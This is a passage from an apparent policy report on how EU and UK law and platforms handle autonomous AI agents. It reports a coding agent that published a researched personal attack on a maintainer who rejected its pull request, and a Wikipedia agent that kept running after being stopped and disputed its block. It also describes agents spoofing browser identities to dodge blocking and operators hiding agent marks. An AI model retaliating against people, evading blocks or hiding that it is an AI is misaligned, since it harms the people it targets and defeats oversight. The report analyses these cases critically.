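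"I think this account is an AI" doesn't meet that standard, since running an AI account is not illegal in itself. A forum member could more plausibly cite EU consumer law, which prohibits traders from posing as consumers, but that argument is about the hidden retailer and would apply equally to a human employee. The member could also argue that the AI Act makes an undeclared agent's posts illegal, since the Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content is broad enough to include information linked to an unlawful activity. But Article 50(1) of the AI Act regulates how a provider designs a system, and it is a stretch to say that a design fault makes a correct answer about a grinder illegal. A platform that rejected such a notice would have a reasonable defence.

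Platforms can still remove an agent under their own terms, but Article 17 then requires them to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the rule applied, any use of automation in the decision and the ways to contest it. The Act exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, and its preamble mentions bots in connection with this exception. The exception fits a spam script better than an agent that writes a few careful replies an hour. Platforms also don't have to provide a statement if they have no electronic contact details for the user.

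Under Article 20, online platforms must accept complaints about these decisions free of charge for at least six months, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome. A platform can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software, even if software wrote the complaint. If an agent's operator files 300 complaints, checking them at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. Small companies are generally exempt from this article, so the coffee forum might not have to handle complaints this way, but the duties on notices and statements of reasons would still apply to it.

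Article 23 offers some protection by requiring a platform, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing reports or complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. This would cover an agent that reports every post by a moderator who banned it, if the reports are clearly baseless. Fluent complaints with a plausible argument are harder to dismiss as manifestly unfounded, and an operator can spread complaints across several accounts.

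The Act gives rights to a "recipient of the service", which it defines as a natural or legal person. An agent is neither, so the complaint belongs to the operator even if the agent drafts it. The Act doesn't require the operator to write the complaint personally, whereas Wikipedia's bot policy in effect does.

Because the Commission's public database has no category for agents, platforms have to file such cases under broader ones. Going by the category names, the likely places are these:

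| Conduct | Likely category | Detail the category leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed autonomy | Scams and/or fraud, with the keyword "inauthentic accounts", or other violations of the platform's terms | Whether a person or an agent ran the account |
| Retaliation | Cyber violence, or illegal or harmful speech | The rejection or ban that came before |
| Ban evasion | Other violations of the platform's terms | The earlier account |
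| Coordinated agent activity | Negative effects on civic discourse or elections, or scams and/or fraud | Which accounts acted together |

A platform could mention the agent in the free-text description of the facts, but researchers would have to search millions of entries for wording that each company chooses. Filing a harmless hiking agent under fraud would misdescribe it, so the category for other violations is better unless someone was cheated.

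### Bots as users in the UK

Under section 55 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, a bot or other automated tool may count as a user if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and the platform doesn't control it. Posts by an outside agent are therefore user-generated content, and a platform can't ignore a threatening post just because no human wrote it.

The Act requires platforms to provide ways to report illegal content and to complain about their decisions. People who are the subject of a post can report it even if they have no account. This would help a volunteer whom an agent attacks on a site the volunteer doesn't use. Users can also complain when a platform removes their content as illegal. Because a bot may count as a user, a literal reading might let an agent complain too, though Parliament seems unlikely to have intended this.

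Many offences depend on a person's state of mind, and a platform judging whether a bot's post is illegal can't sensibly ask what the bot intended. Section 192 of the Act requires the platform to consider the conduct and mental state of the person who may be assumed to control the bot, or of the actual controller if the platform knows who that is. A moderator can therefore decide that an agent's post amounts to illegal harassment without first identifying the operator.

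This assumption makes removal easier, but it doesn't identify anyone who can receive a warning, correct the agent's instructions or explain what happened. It is also awkward when an agent does something its operator never asked for. If the operator asked only for bug fixes and the agent began to threaten a maintainer, the platform would have to attribute an intent to threaten to someone who may have had none.

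### Amazon v. Perplexity

No statute discussed so far requires an agent to identify itself to a website's computers, as opposed to the people who use the site. Amazon has tried to establish such an obligation in the US courts by suing Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for customers. Browsers normally send websites a "user-agent string", a short text that identifies the software. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome.

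Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to adopt a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

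The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August. The assistant sends screenshots of the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The customer's browser carries out those instructions, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminals.

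Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling. A software industry association supported the request, warning of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent's conduct, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

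The dispute has since moved towards contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint, filed on 21 September, in which Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, a Meta AI assistant that Amazon says doesn't identify itself while browsing. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. The August ruling concerned only the injunction, so Perplexity's liability remains undecided.

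The court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. But PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports, citing Perplexity's brief, that Amazon had acknowledged that those terms bind only its users. Amazon therefore has a clearer contract with its customers than with Perplexity, but suing customers would be bad for business.

Forums and code-hosting sites may be in a stronger position. The operator of the coffee account accepted the forum's rules when registering, so the forum has a contract it can enforce against the operator if it can find them. The agent also probably runs on a server that contacts the forum directly, and Ropes & Gray point out that a court might treat that design differently. They also describe an earlier case in which LinkedIn obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction against the data company hiQ, after a court found that scraping and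 fake profiles had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Few volunteer-run forums could afford to bring such a case.

### Which conduct platforms must handle

The law covers retaliation best, but only when the retaliation is illegal. Threats and criminal harassment trigger duties in both the EU and the UK, whether a person or an agent wrote them. An EU notice can also cover defamation where national law makes the content unlawful. A hostile but lawful blog post about a maintainer, or a stream of polite complaints, is a matter for the host's own rules.

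A platform's obligations on coordinated agent activity depend mainly on its size. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce certain risks to society, including those from inauthentic use or automated exploitation of their services. A network of agents that interferes in an election would fall under this duty. But the Act refers to "intentional manipulation", so it is less clear what a platform must do about agents with different operators that start acting together without anyone planning it. Smaller platforms must respond to illegal posts from a network of agents but have no comparable duty to look for the network itself.

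Undisclosed autonomy is often unlawful in the EU, but the agent's provider has the duty to prevent it. Platforms can ban it, require a label or allow it. If they want operators to disclose who they are in countries without a rule like Article 50(1), they have to require it in their own terms.

The law covers ban evasion least. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but it doesn't specify how to keep them from returning under another name. The duty to suspend doesn't apply at all if the original ban was for low-quality fixes or undeclared automation. Platforms have to define in their own terms who counts as the same user, and their staff have to find the evidence.

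## Case reports of agents that retaliated after a rejection or a ban

Two cases from early 2026 show what platforms may face when retaliation breaks no law and only their own rules apply. In February, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. In March, an agent that Wikipedia had blocked accused editors of misconduct and continued the dispute on other sites. The February case is a much clearer example of retaliation.

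### The rejected matplotlib contribution

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh is one of its volunteer maintainers. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) is the first of four posts on the case. In it, he explains that a surge of poor AI-assisted code had led the project to require every contribution to have a human behind it who can show that they understand the change.

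On 10 February an account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request to replace one function with a faster equivalent in three files. Shambaugh had found this improvement and written it up as a "good first issue", a small task that projects set aside for newcomers. Describing and measuring it took him longer than making the change would have. He did the extra work so that a beginner could learn from the task and perhaps stay with the project, and that effort is wasted if an agent does the task instead.

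The agent's website identified it as an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. Willison (2026) also noticed a row of crustacean emoji on its profile, a common sign of OpenClaw. Shambaugh cited the website when he closed the request and wrote that "this issue is intended for human contributors". The agent replied about 30 minutes later, according to DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*. The reply linked to a new post on the agent's blog and ended with "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting Matplotlib", as quoted in The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026).

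The blog post was about 1,100 words long and had Shambaugh's full name in its title. The agent accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity, and claimed that he was protecting a "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information it had found online to argue that he was "better than this". It had gone through his earlier contributions and called him a hypocrite because the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him but rejected its own 36% one. The comparison was weak, because the agent had taken the 36% figure from Shambaugh's own benchmarks in the issue, according to the cached copy of the pull request in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*. The maintainers also later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

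The agent then published an account of what it had done, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). Under the heading "Counterattack", it lists writing the post, publishing it and linking to it from the closed request. The lessons include "Research is weaponizable", and the next steps include watching for Shambaugh's response and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers. The account holder has named the target, the motive and each step taken, and reviewers of harassment reports rarely get evidence this good.

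Other maintainers asked the agent to behave. Shambaugh replied in the thread that such a post was a "wholly inappropriate response to having a PR closed" and pointed to the project's code of conduct, but he was also somewhat forgiving. The agent published an apology dated 11 February, which is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. In it, the agent conceded that its response had been "personal and unfair" and promised to read projects' policies before contributing. The Register cautions that a person may have written the apology.

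The agent kept working. On 12 February, Rathbun reported in *Morning Later* that it had checked on pull requests in seven projects and finished small fixes in two more. One project had just closed one of the agent's pull requests as a duplicate and offered a co-author credit. Shambaugh knows of no further attacks, so rejection alone doesn't seem to have been enough to make the agent retaliate.

It is unclear how long the attack stayed online. The Register found that someone had taken it down but couldn't establish who, while Shambaugh later wrote that it had not come down after the apology. Shambaugh informally estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. This suggests that many people judged him on the agent's version alone. Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up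 and attributed to him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the outlet withdrew the article.

### The operator's statement and the personality file

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length, the operator described a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent did.

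The agent had instructions to find bugs, fix them and open pull requests. It scheduled most of this work itself, including regular checks for replies on GitHub. It was also supposed to blog often about its work and its dealings with people on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The agent therefore already had a place to publish an attack and a standing instruction to write about such encounters.

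The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long. They included "what code did you fix?", "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only "you should act more professional".

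The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology to Shambaugh, which began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". The statement doesn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Missing the post might excuse an operator for the first few hours, but this one had heard about the reaction and responded to it.

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session and may edit. The published file describes the agent as "a scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, push back when necessary, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it is right. Under "The Only Real Rule", the file forbids being an asshole or leaking private information and describes everything else as "fair game".

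Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no tricks for getting around a model's safeguards and doesn't call for attacks on anyone. The operator relied on its one-sentence rule against behaving badly, which failed. A setting that held posts for approval would have been more dependable.

### Who was behind the attack

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his own odds for each. The table lists the main evidence he cites.

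| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instruction or approval | 75% | 59 hours of unbroken activity; research and long posts too fast for a person; prose unlike the operator's; an apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | An anonymous account that nobody can verify; no logs from outside GitHub; the means to send instructions at any time; six days of silence |
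| A person posed as an AI | 5% | No known attack of this kind before; a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook |

The activity record is the strongest evidence that an agent was involved. Shambaugh compiled it from public GitHub data and found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, which no one person could have kept up by hand. The attack came eight hours into that period.

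But the record is much weaker evidence of whether the operator ordered the attack, because typing an instruction takes only a minute. In a later interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that the attack took up only one or two of the 59 hours and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time. The post's prose is also weak evidence, because an agent would write in its usual style whether or not someone had asked for the post.

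The evidence that separates the two most likely explanations is weaker. The operator denies involvement, the agent commented that its operator had corrected it only afterwards, and the personality file is consistent with what happened. All of this comes from the operator or from accounts the operator controlled. An operator who wanted to stir up trouble might also have staged more than one attack, and would have had little reason to expect a dispute over a chart library to attract so much attention. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. His 75% estimate seems reasonable, but it depends on partly believing an anonymous operator who has a reason to play down their role.

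Even if the agent acted alone, the operator has little defence, because they either gave it combative instructions or let it write its own without checking them. Some lines in the file have spelling mistakes that point to a human author, while others read like AI writing. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some of the file and the agent changed the rest.

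### What GitHub did

Little is known about GitHub's response. A spokesperson referred The Register to the terms on machine accounts. The Register notes that GitHub doesn't specify whether the account holder must have a working public email address, answer inquiries or take part in any grievance process beyond the existing abuse reports. The Register also wrote to the Gmail address on the agent's GitHub account but had received no reply by publication.

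Someone was nominally responsible for the account, but neither Shambaugh nor the press could reach them. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to leave the account up as a public record. The agent was no longer active by the time of his fourth post. He doesn't say whether the operator or GitHub stopped it, so it's unclear from this case how well a GitHub sanction would have worked.

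### TomWikiAssist and HermeneuticMind

TomWikiAssist, the agent that Wikipedia's volunteers recognised by its prose, started editing in the first week of March 2026. It ran on OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude model. In a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it listed Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight as articles it had written. The Wikipedian calls the Long Bets article a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one.

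Editors flagged the writing on 6 March. The agent soon admitted that it was an AI, named the software it ran on, and added a notice to its user page taking "responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its work. Wikipedia's bot policy, however, requires a human operator to take that responsibility. The editor Chaotic Enby blocked the account as an unapproved bot.

Another editor had also tried to stop the agent by technical means. This seemed to work at first, but a second attempt some days later failed. The editor then searched the agent's public code history and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. If that is right, the operator was still maintaining the agent while it argued with Wikipedia's editors.

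Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, where other editors leave them messages. Chaotic Enby asked the agent there what it was for. The agent answered at length and named the man it said was its operator. The Wikipedian writes that it gave his full name without anyone asking, but according to the agent, editors had already asked who was running it.

After the second attempt to stop it, the agent posted what amounted to a formal complaint on its talk page. It objected that an editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and described the attempt to stop it as harassment. It also claimed that questions about its operator's identity were an attack on a private individual, although it had just published his name. Because the block kept it off the noticeboard for such complaints, it asked uninvolved editors to consider filing one for it. Wikipedia then blocked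 it from the talk page too.

In *The Interrogation*, a blog post of 12 March, TomWikiAssist (2026) accepted the block as fair but objected to the questions that followed. It didn't mention the complaint it had filed. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* reports that the agent also warned others about the attempt to stop it on Moltbook, the social network for agents.

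The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent. He told 404 Media that "a bunch of important stuff" was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could add it. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) adds that he told it to contribute to articles it found interesting. Jacobs therefore sent the agent to Wikipedia but let it choose its subjects. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* reports that he also said he might have suggested writing about the episode, so the angry blog posts that made the case famous may have been partly his idea.

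Probably none of this counts as retaliation. If a human editor had objected to an insult on their own talk page, most people would see an ordinary grievance, even if the rest of the complaint was weak. The blog post was one-sided, but the agent accepted the decision and mostly described how people had treated it. As far as the reports show, it did not research anyone's past. The problem for Wikipedia was that volunteers spent time arguing with software after the block should have ended the argument.

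On 19 March, editors reported that a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Wikipedia blocked it and it went quiet. Nobody identified an operator. The account caused much less conflict than TomWikiAssist, although it had concealed much more. A rule designed around TomWikiAssist's complaints would have done nothing about HermeneuticMind, arguably the more worrying account.

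### Harassment, private information and posts on other sites

A rule against harassment can cover what the matplotlib agent did without mentioning AI. Shambaugh applied the project's existing code of conduct, and the agent acknowledged in its apology that it had broken the code. Its comment in the thread, which made an accusation and linked to the blog post, would have been a breach even if the code had not applied to the post itself.

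Rules on private information fit less well. They usually prohibit publishing someone's address or linking a pseudonym to a real name. Shambaugh already contributed under his own name, and the agent used material from the open internet. He had also removed his details from data brokers well before the attack, so the agent may have had little to find. An agent could have published the home address of someone less careful within half an hour of that person closing a pull request, and the ordinary rule would then apply.

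In the Wikipedia case, the agent revealed its own operator's identity. Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing editors' identities is designed for cases in which one person exposes another. The Wikipedian asks whether any human is responsible for a disclosure by an agent and whether it matters if the name is correct. Accuracy matters a good deal, because an agent could just as easily name a stranger. The safest response is probably to hide the name at once and treat it as a lead to check privately.

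Posts on other sites are the hardest to deal with, and both agents published them. GitHub hosted the matplotlib project, the agent's account and the blog with the attack, so one company could have acted on all three. Wikipedia could not act on a blog on GitHub or a post on Moltbook, and it had no stronger sanction left after blocking the agent. A platform in that position can support the editor and report the post to its host, but the host sees only an angry post about a stranger and may not know about the ban that led to it.

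Platforms could write a rule that treats an attack on another site as harassment if it was made in response to a decision on their own site. The rule would have to be narrow enough to allow criticism of the platform. Platforms shouldn't punish a banned user for writing "the moderators treated me unfairly" on a personal blog, even if software drafted the post. The rule would instead apply to publishing research into a moderator's life and motives, so it would cover the attack on Shambaugh but not *The Interrogation*.

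### Whether it matters who wrote the attack

Shambaugh calls whether a person directed the attack or the agent came up with it "a distinction with little difference". A person giving the orders could use a hundred agents to ruin thousands of reputations, while an agent acting without orders would be software attacking a human who was in its way. The victim faces the same post and search results either way. One Wikipedia editor made a similar argument about TomWikiAssist, saying that editors would take the same action against a human pretending to be an agent.

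This is right about the first response. A moderator can judge whether a post is abusive from the post and the events before it, and shouldn't make the victim prove how it came to be written. If platforms required that proof before acting, Shambaugh would have gone six days without help, and would then have had only a statement that nobody could verify.

A reader commenting on Shambaugh's blog objected that authorship matters, because confusion about it lets people pass off deliberate attacks as innocent errors. If platforms treated autonomy as an excuse, operators would have an incentive to claim that their agents had acted on their own. Holding operators responsible whether or not they directed the attack removes that incentive, and GitHub's terms already do this.

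Autonomy matters more after the first response. A person who receives a warning knows what they did and can decide to stop. The matplotlib agent apologised within about a day, but an apology from an agent that can rewrite its own instructions is weak assurance of how it will behave in its next session. The agent was also active continuously for 51 hours after the attack, and could have attacked several more maintainers while its operator slept. The operator could have stopped it within a minute by shutting down the virtual machine.

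In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent disputed that its operator was to blame. It argued that a boss can dismiss an employee but an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. That is wrong, since an operator can switch an agent off or take away its login. The agent also seemed to confuse itself with its operator, which is another reason to deal with the human.

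The operator was switching between several model providers, so a provider that cut the agent off might have delayed it only until the next switch. Shambaugh notes that some OpenClaw agents run on open models on people's own computers, where no provider can cut them off. A platform can still suspend the account, which may be the only quick remedy when nobody knows who the operator is. Suspending an agent carries less risk of injustice than suspending a person, because an agent wrongly stopped for a day loses only a day's output. But if the account actually belongs to a human, that person would lose access to their work.

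### How common this is

A few famous cases can't show how often agents retaliate. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists six reports on the matplotlib case, but all six concern the same agent and victim. Shambaugh wrote four of them, and another is Ars Technica's retraction notice for its article.

The cases that become known are also unusual. Both agents said they were AI agents and kept public blogs, which gave reporters material to quote. Shambaugh had the time and skill to investigate, and spent hours on a public reply the same day. A maintainer who received a threatening private message from an undeclared agent might delete it, or never suspect that software had sent it. HermeneuticMind would probably have gone unnoticed outside Wikipedia without TomWikiAssist.

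There is also no good count of agents to compare the cases with. Shambaugh estimates that hundreds of thousands of computers have OpenClaw-type software. If 200,000 agents were active and one in a thousand attacked someone, there would be 200 attacks, and the press might still cover only one or two. It is equally possible that the matplotlib attack was almost the only one at the time, and the published cases are consistent with both possibilities.

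Evidence from other projects is thin but somewhat reassuring. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project curl, had dealt with poor AI-written bug reports for two years when he spoke to The Register. He said nearly everyone whose report he questioned argued back, but he couldn't recall a personal attack. He believed most of these reports came from people forwarding AI text, so his experience may be weak evidence about agents. Still, it suggests that stubborn argument is far more common than retaliation, and that a report form with a single category for both would mostly collect reports of arguing.

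Both agents also ran on OpenClaw within weeks of its spread, when its default file included an instruction to have opinions. Agents on newer software might retaliate less, or do so more skilfully.

### Retaliation and the four questions

Existing harassment rules cover most retaliation by agents. The main gap is attacks published on other sites. A platform can close this gap by rewording its rule to include them.

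A reviewer who saw only the blog post about Shambaugh would find a harsh opinion about a software maintainer. To recognise it as retaliation, the reviewer also needs to see the closed pull request, the half-hour between closure and reply, and the comment linking the account to the blog. Reviewers need some of this evidence when a human retaliates too, but for an agent they should also check the account's activity over several days and who registered it.

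The operator has to answer for a retaliating agent, because only the operator can change its instructions or turn it off. The usual sanctions are also incomplete. A block on Wikipedia, for example, doesn't affect what the agent publishes elsewhere. On GitHub, retaliation calls for both suspending and flagging the agent, and for keeping a copy of its posts as evidence, since Shambaugh had good reason to want a record.

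By the test, retaliation needs an "agent suspected" marker on the harassment category rather than its own category. The form should also ask for a link to the earlier rejection or ban, which takes the reporter a few seconds and gives the reviewer context missing from the attack. The marker should stay private because a public label would invite disputes over whether the accused account is an agent. Under one of Shambaugh's posts, a commenter accused another of being an AI agent, and the reply was that there was no proof and that the accusation was defamatory.

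## Surveys and counts of declared and undeclared agents

The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer had a website that identified it as an agent. Researchers who count agents rely on signs like this, so their figures mostly cover agents that declare themselves or run on tools that leave a mark by default. Policy surveys and user complaints add some information about the rest, but both often treat unsupervised agents as part of a wider problem with AI-written material.

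### What the developers of 30 agents disclose

Staufer and colleagues describe 30 widely used products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five are browser agents, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public documents, websites and demos, but didn't test how the agents behave. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

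For 21 of the 30 products, the index found no documented default of telling users or outsiders that they are dealing with an AI. Its introduction makes the stronger claim that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature". The evidence doesn't quite support that, because an agent may disclose that it is an AI even if its documentation never mentions it, and only a test could show whether it does. The index also predates the EU's disclosure duty, so some defaults may have changed.

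The products also differ in how they identify themselves to websites. Seven publish stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a website can check. Six use strings like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits look like an ordinary customer's. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify them with a public key. The company Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

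Other users can't see any of this. If the coffee retailer ran its account through ChatGPT Agent, the forum's server could verify which product sent each reply, but members would still see a first name and a kitchen. To inform them, the forum would have to turn the signature into a label, which would identify the product but not the retailer.

The business platforms generally leave it to their customers to disclose that an agent is an AI. This is partly reasonable, since a platform company can't know whether a customer's agent will sort invoices or talk to strangers. But the customer may assume that the product already handles disclosure.

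The index covers ready-made products and doesn't include OpenClaw, the software behind both agents in the case reports. The index therefore provides little information about agents that people assemble themselves, where disclosure depends on what the operator writes in an instruction file.

### Counting coding agents on GitHub

The best counts come from code hosting, because the version-control system Git records an author, a time and a message for every commit, or saved set of changes. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched records of more than 180 million repositories on GitHub and other sites. They used snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and looked for four kinds of trace:

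- an account that belongs to the agent, which they recognised by its email address
- a line in the commit message, such as a credit to Claude as co-author
- a suffix that a tool adds to the developer's name, such as "(aider)"
- a configuration file for the agent in a project with few or no marked commits

Each method finds agents that the others miss. Only four projects in the first snapshot had a configuration file for the coding tool Aider, but the search for name suffixes found 355 developers who had used it for 25,215 commits.

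The difference is largest for Anthropic's Claude Code. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 of its commits in the October 2025 snapshot, but only 28,154 (3.3%) came from the agent's own account. Nearly all the others had a line in the commit message naming the tool, and a developer's account was usually attached. A platform that counted only agents' own accounts would therefore miss about 97% of these commits, even though most of the missed commits disclose the agent's use.

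Results also depend on whether researchers look at commits or pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus compared their figures with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. AIDev contains 5,137 pull requests by Claude Code and 814,522 by OpenAI's Codex, but the census found only 843 marked Codex commits. This is partly because projects often squash a Codex pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which erases the agent's mark.

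Khosravani and Mockus found 315,426 projects with at least one commit bearing an agent's mark between December 2025 and April 2026. In those projects, such commits rose from 1.6% of activity in December to 6.7% by March, excluding activity by traditional bots. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agentic Much?* that 22.20% to 28.66% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. The results are compatible because Robbes and colleagues count a project as an adopter after a single trace of an agent, even if people write nearly all its code.

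Neither figure measures autonomy. Robbes and colleagues point out that a developer may approve every action or let the agent work almost alone, and the mark can be the same either way. Khosravani and Mockus likewise interpret a line in the commit message as a sign that an agent "touched" the commit. The share of projects with unsupervised agents could be far smaller than a quarter, and these methods can't estimate it.

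### Why a missing mark proves little

All four traces depend on default behavior that an operator can change. Claude Code has a setting that removes its marks from commits, according to Robbes and colleagues. Codex lets users change the prefix it gives to branches, the separate copies of the code in which it works. Counts can depend heavily on one such default. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists about 49,800 matches on GitHub for the prefix "devin/", used by the coding agent Devin, but only 14,800 for the agent's account name.

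Agents built into a code editor may leave no mark on commits. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude configuration files in 21,078 projects, and 63.6% of those projects also had marked commits. In the remaining 7,671, developers may have used Claude without leaving a mark, or added the file and never used Claude.

Some projects even ask contributors to remove marks of AI use. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular repositories for files that instruct coding agents and found them in 6,006. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, more require disclosure (5.7%) than prohibit it (1.9%). A language model did most of the classification, so the exact shares are uncertain, but individual policies confirm that projects disagree. The policy for the Python library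 Requests tells contributors to remove AI co-author tags and take "full ownership of every line". A missing tag can therefore mean either that a developer followed the project's rules or that an operator was hiding the use of an agent.

Searches for agents can also return people by mistake. In one sample of eight commits matched on the author name "Claude", Khosravani and Mockus found that none came from the agent; the commits were apparently made by people named Claude.

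An operator can therefore easily pass an agent off as a person by registering an account under a human name, switching off the line that credits the agent and keeping configuration files out of the project. The agent's work then counts as human activity in every dataset described here. Khosravani and Mockus call their totals a lower bound and say they don't know what share of all agent activity they found. Using several methods turned up 30 times as many commits as using one, so the single method missed most of them, but the number that all the methods miss is still unknown.

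A mark that identifies work as an agent's is useful evidence for someone reviewing a report. Khosravani and Mockus checked 92 commits from agents' own accounts in each of two snapshots, and all were correct matches. A missing mark is almost no help in telling whether an agent or a person did the work.

### What open-source projects allow

Many projects now have written rules on AI contributions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) is one of the larger surveys of these rules and classifies 281 policies. Hora and Robbes had already published a smaller survey, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026). *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) is a close reading of rules and debates in 67 projects and communities.

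| | Hora and Robbes | Hora and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they looked | 1,000 most popular repositories | 2,000 most popular, plus 36 well-known projects and organisations | 800 most popular, then links from the first 37 cases |
| Policies or cases | 118 | 281 | 67 |
| Allow AI-assisted code | 78% | 83.3% | No estimate |
| Oppose it | 22% discourage it | 14.9% forbid it | No estimate |
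| Require disclosure | 51% | 48.8% | No estimate |
| Require human involvement | 74% | 67.3%, at a high level | No estimate |

The percentages are shares of policies, not of projects. Hora and colleagues found a policy in 245 of the 2,000 popular repositories, or about 12%, and the 42 bans amount to about 2% of all the repositories. They found no AI rule in most of the projects, so a contributor who didn't mention using an agent there would have broken no specific rule.

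Yang and colleagues give more prominence to bans. They sort projects into three groups: those that prohibit AI, those that allow it within limits and hold a person accountable, and those that apply only their existing quality standards. They state that they did not set out to estimate how common each approach is, so the grouping doesn't show that a third of projects prohibit AI. They also found projects by following links from one policy to another, which tends to lead to projects that debate the subject publicly.

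Hora and colleagues interpret the rise from 78% to 83.3% as a sign that projects aren't becoming more restrictive. The comparison is weak because the two surveys used different categories, and "discourage" is broader than "forbid". The first survey classed 51% of policies as welcoming AI, while the second classed only 7.1% as encouraging it, and opinion is unlikely to have shifted that far in a few months.

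The growth in written policies is much clearer. In the 10,000 most popular repositories, Hora and colleagues found 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 8 from 2025 and 84 from 2026. Some of the new files may contain older rules, since one project recorded moving its policy into a separate file. Projects had already revised about half of the 92 files.

Policies are stricter about conversation than about code. Of the 281 policies, 27.8% forbid AI in comments, discussions or reviews and 13.9% permit it. The database project DuckDB, for example, says that comments "are expected to be written by humans". These rules apply more directly than the rules on code to agents that argue with moderators. They resemble Wikipedia's requirement that operators answer questions about their bots themselves.

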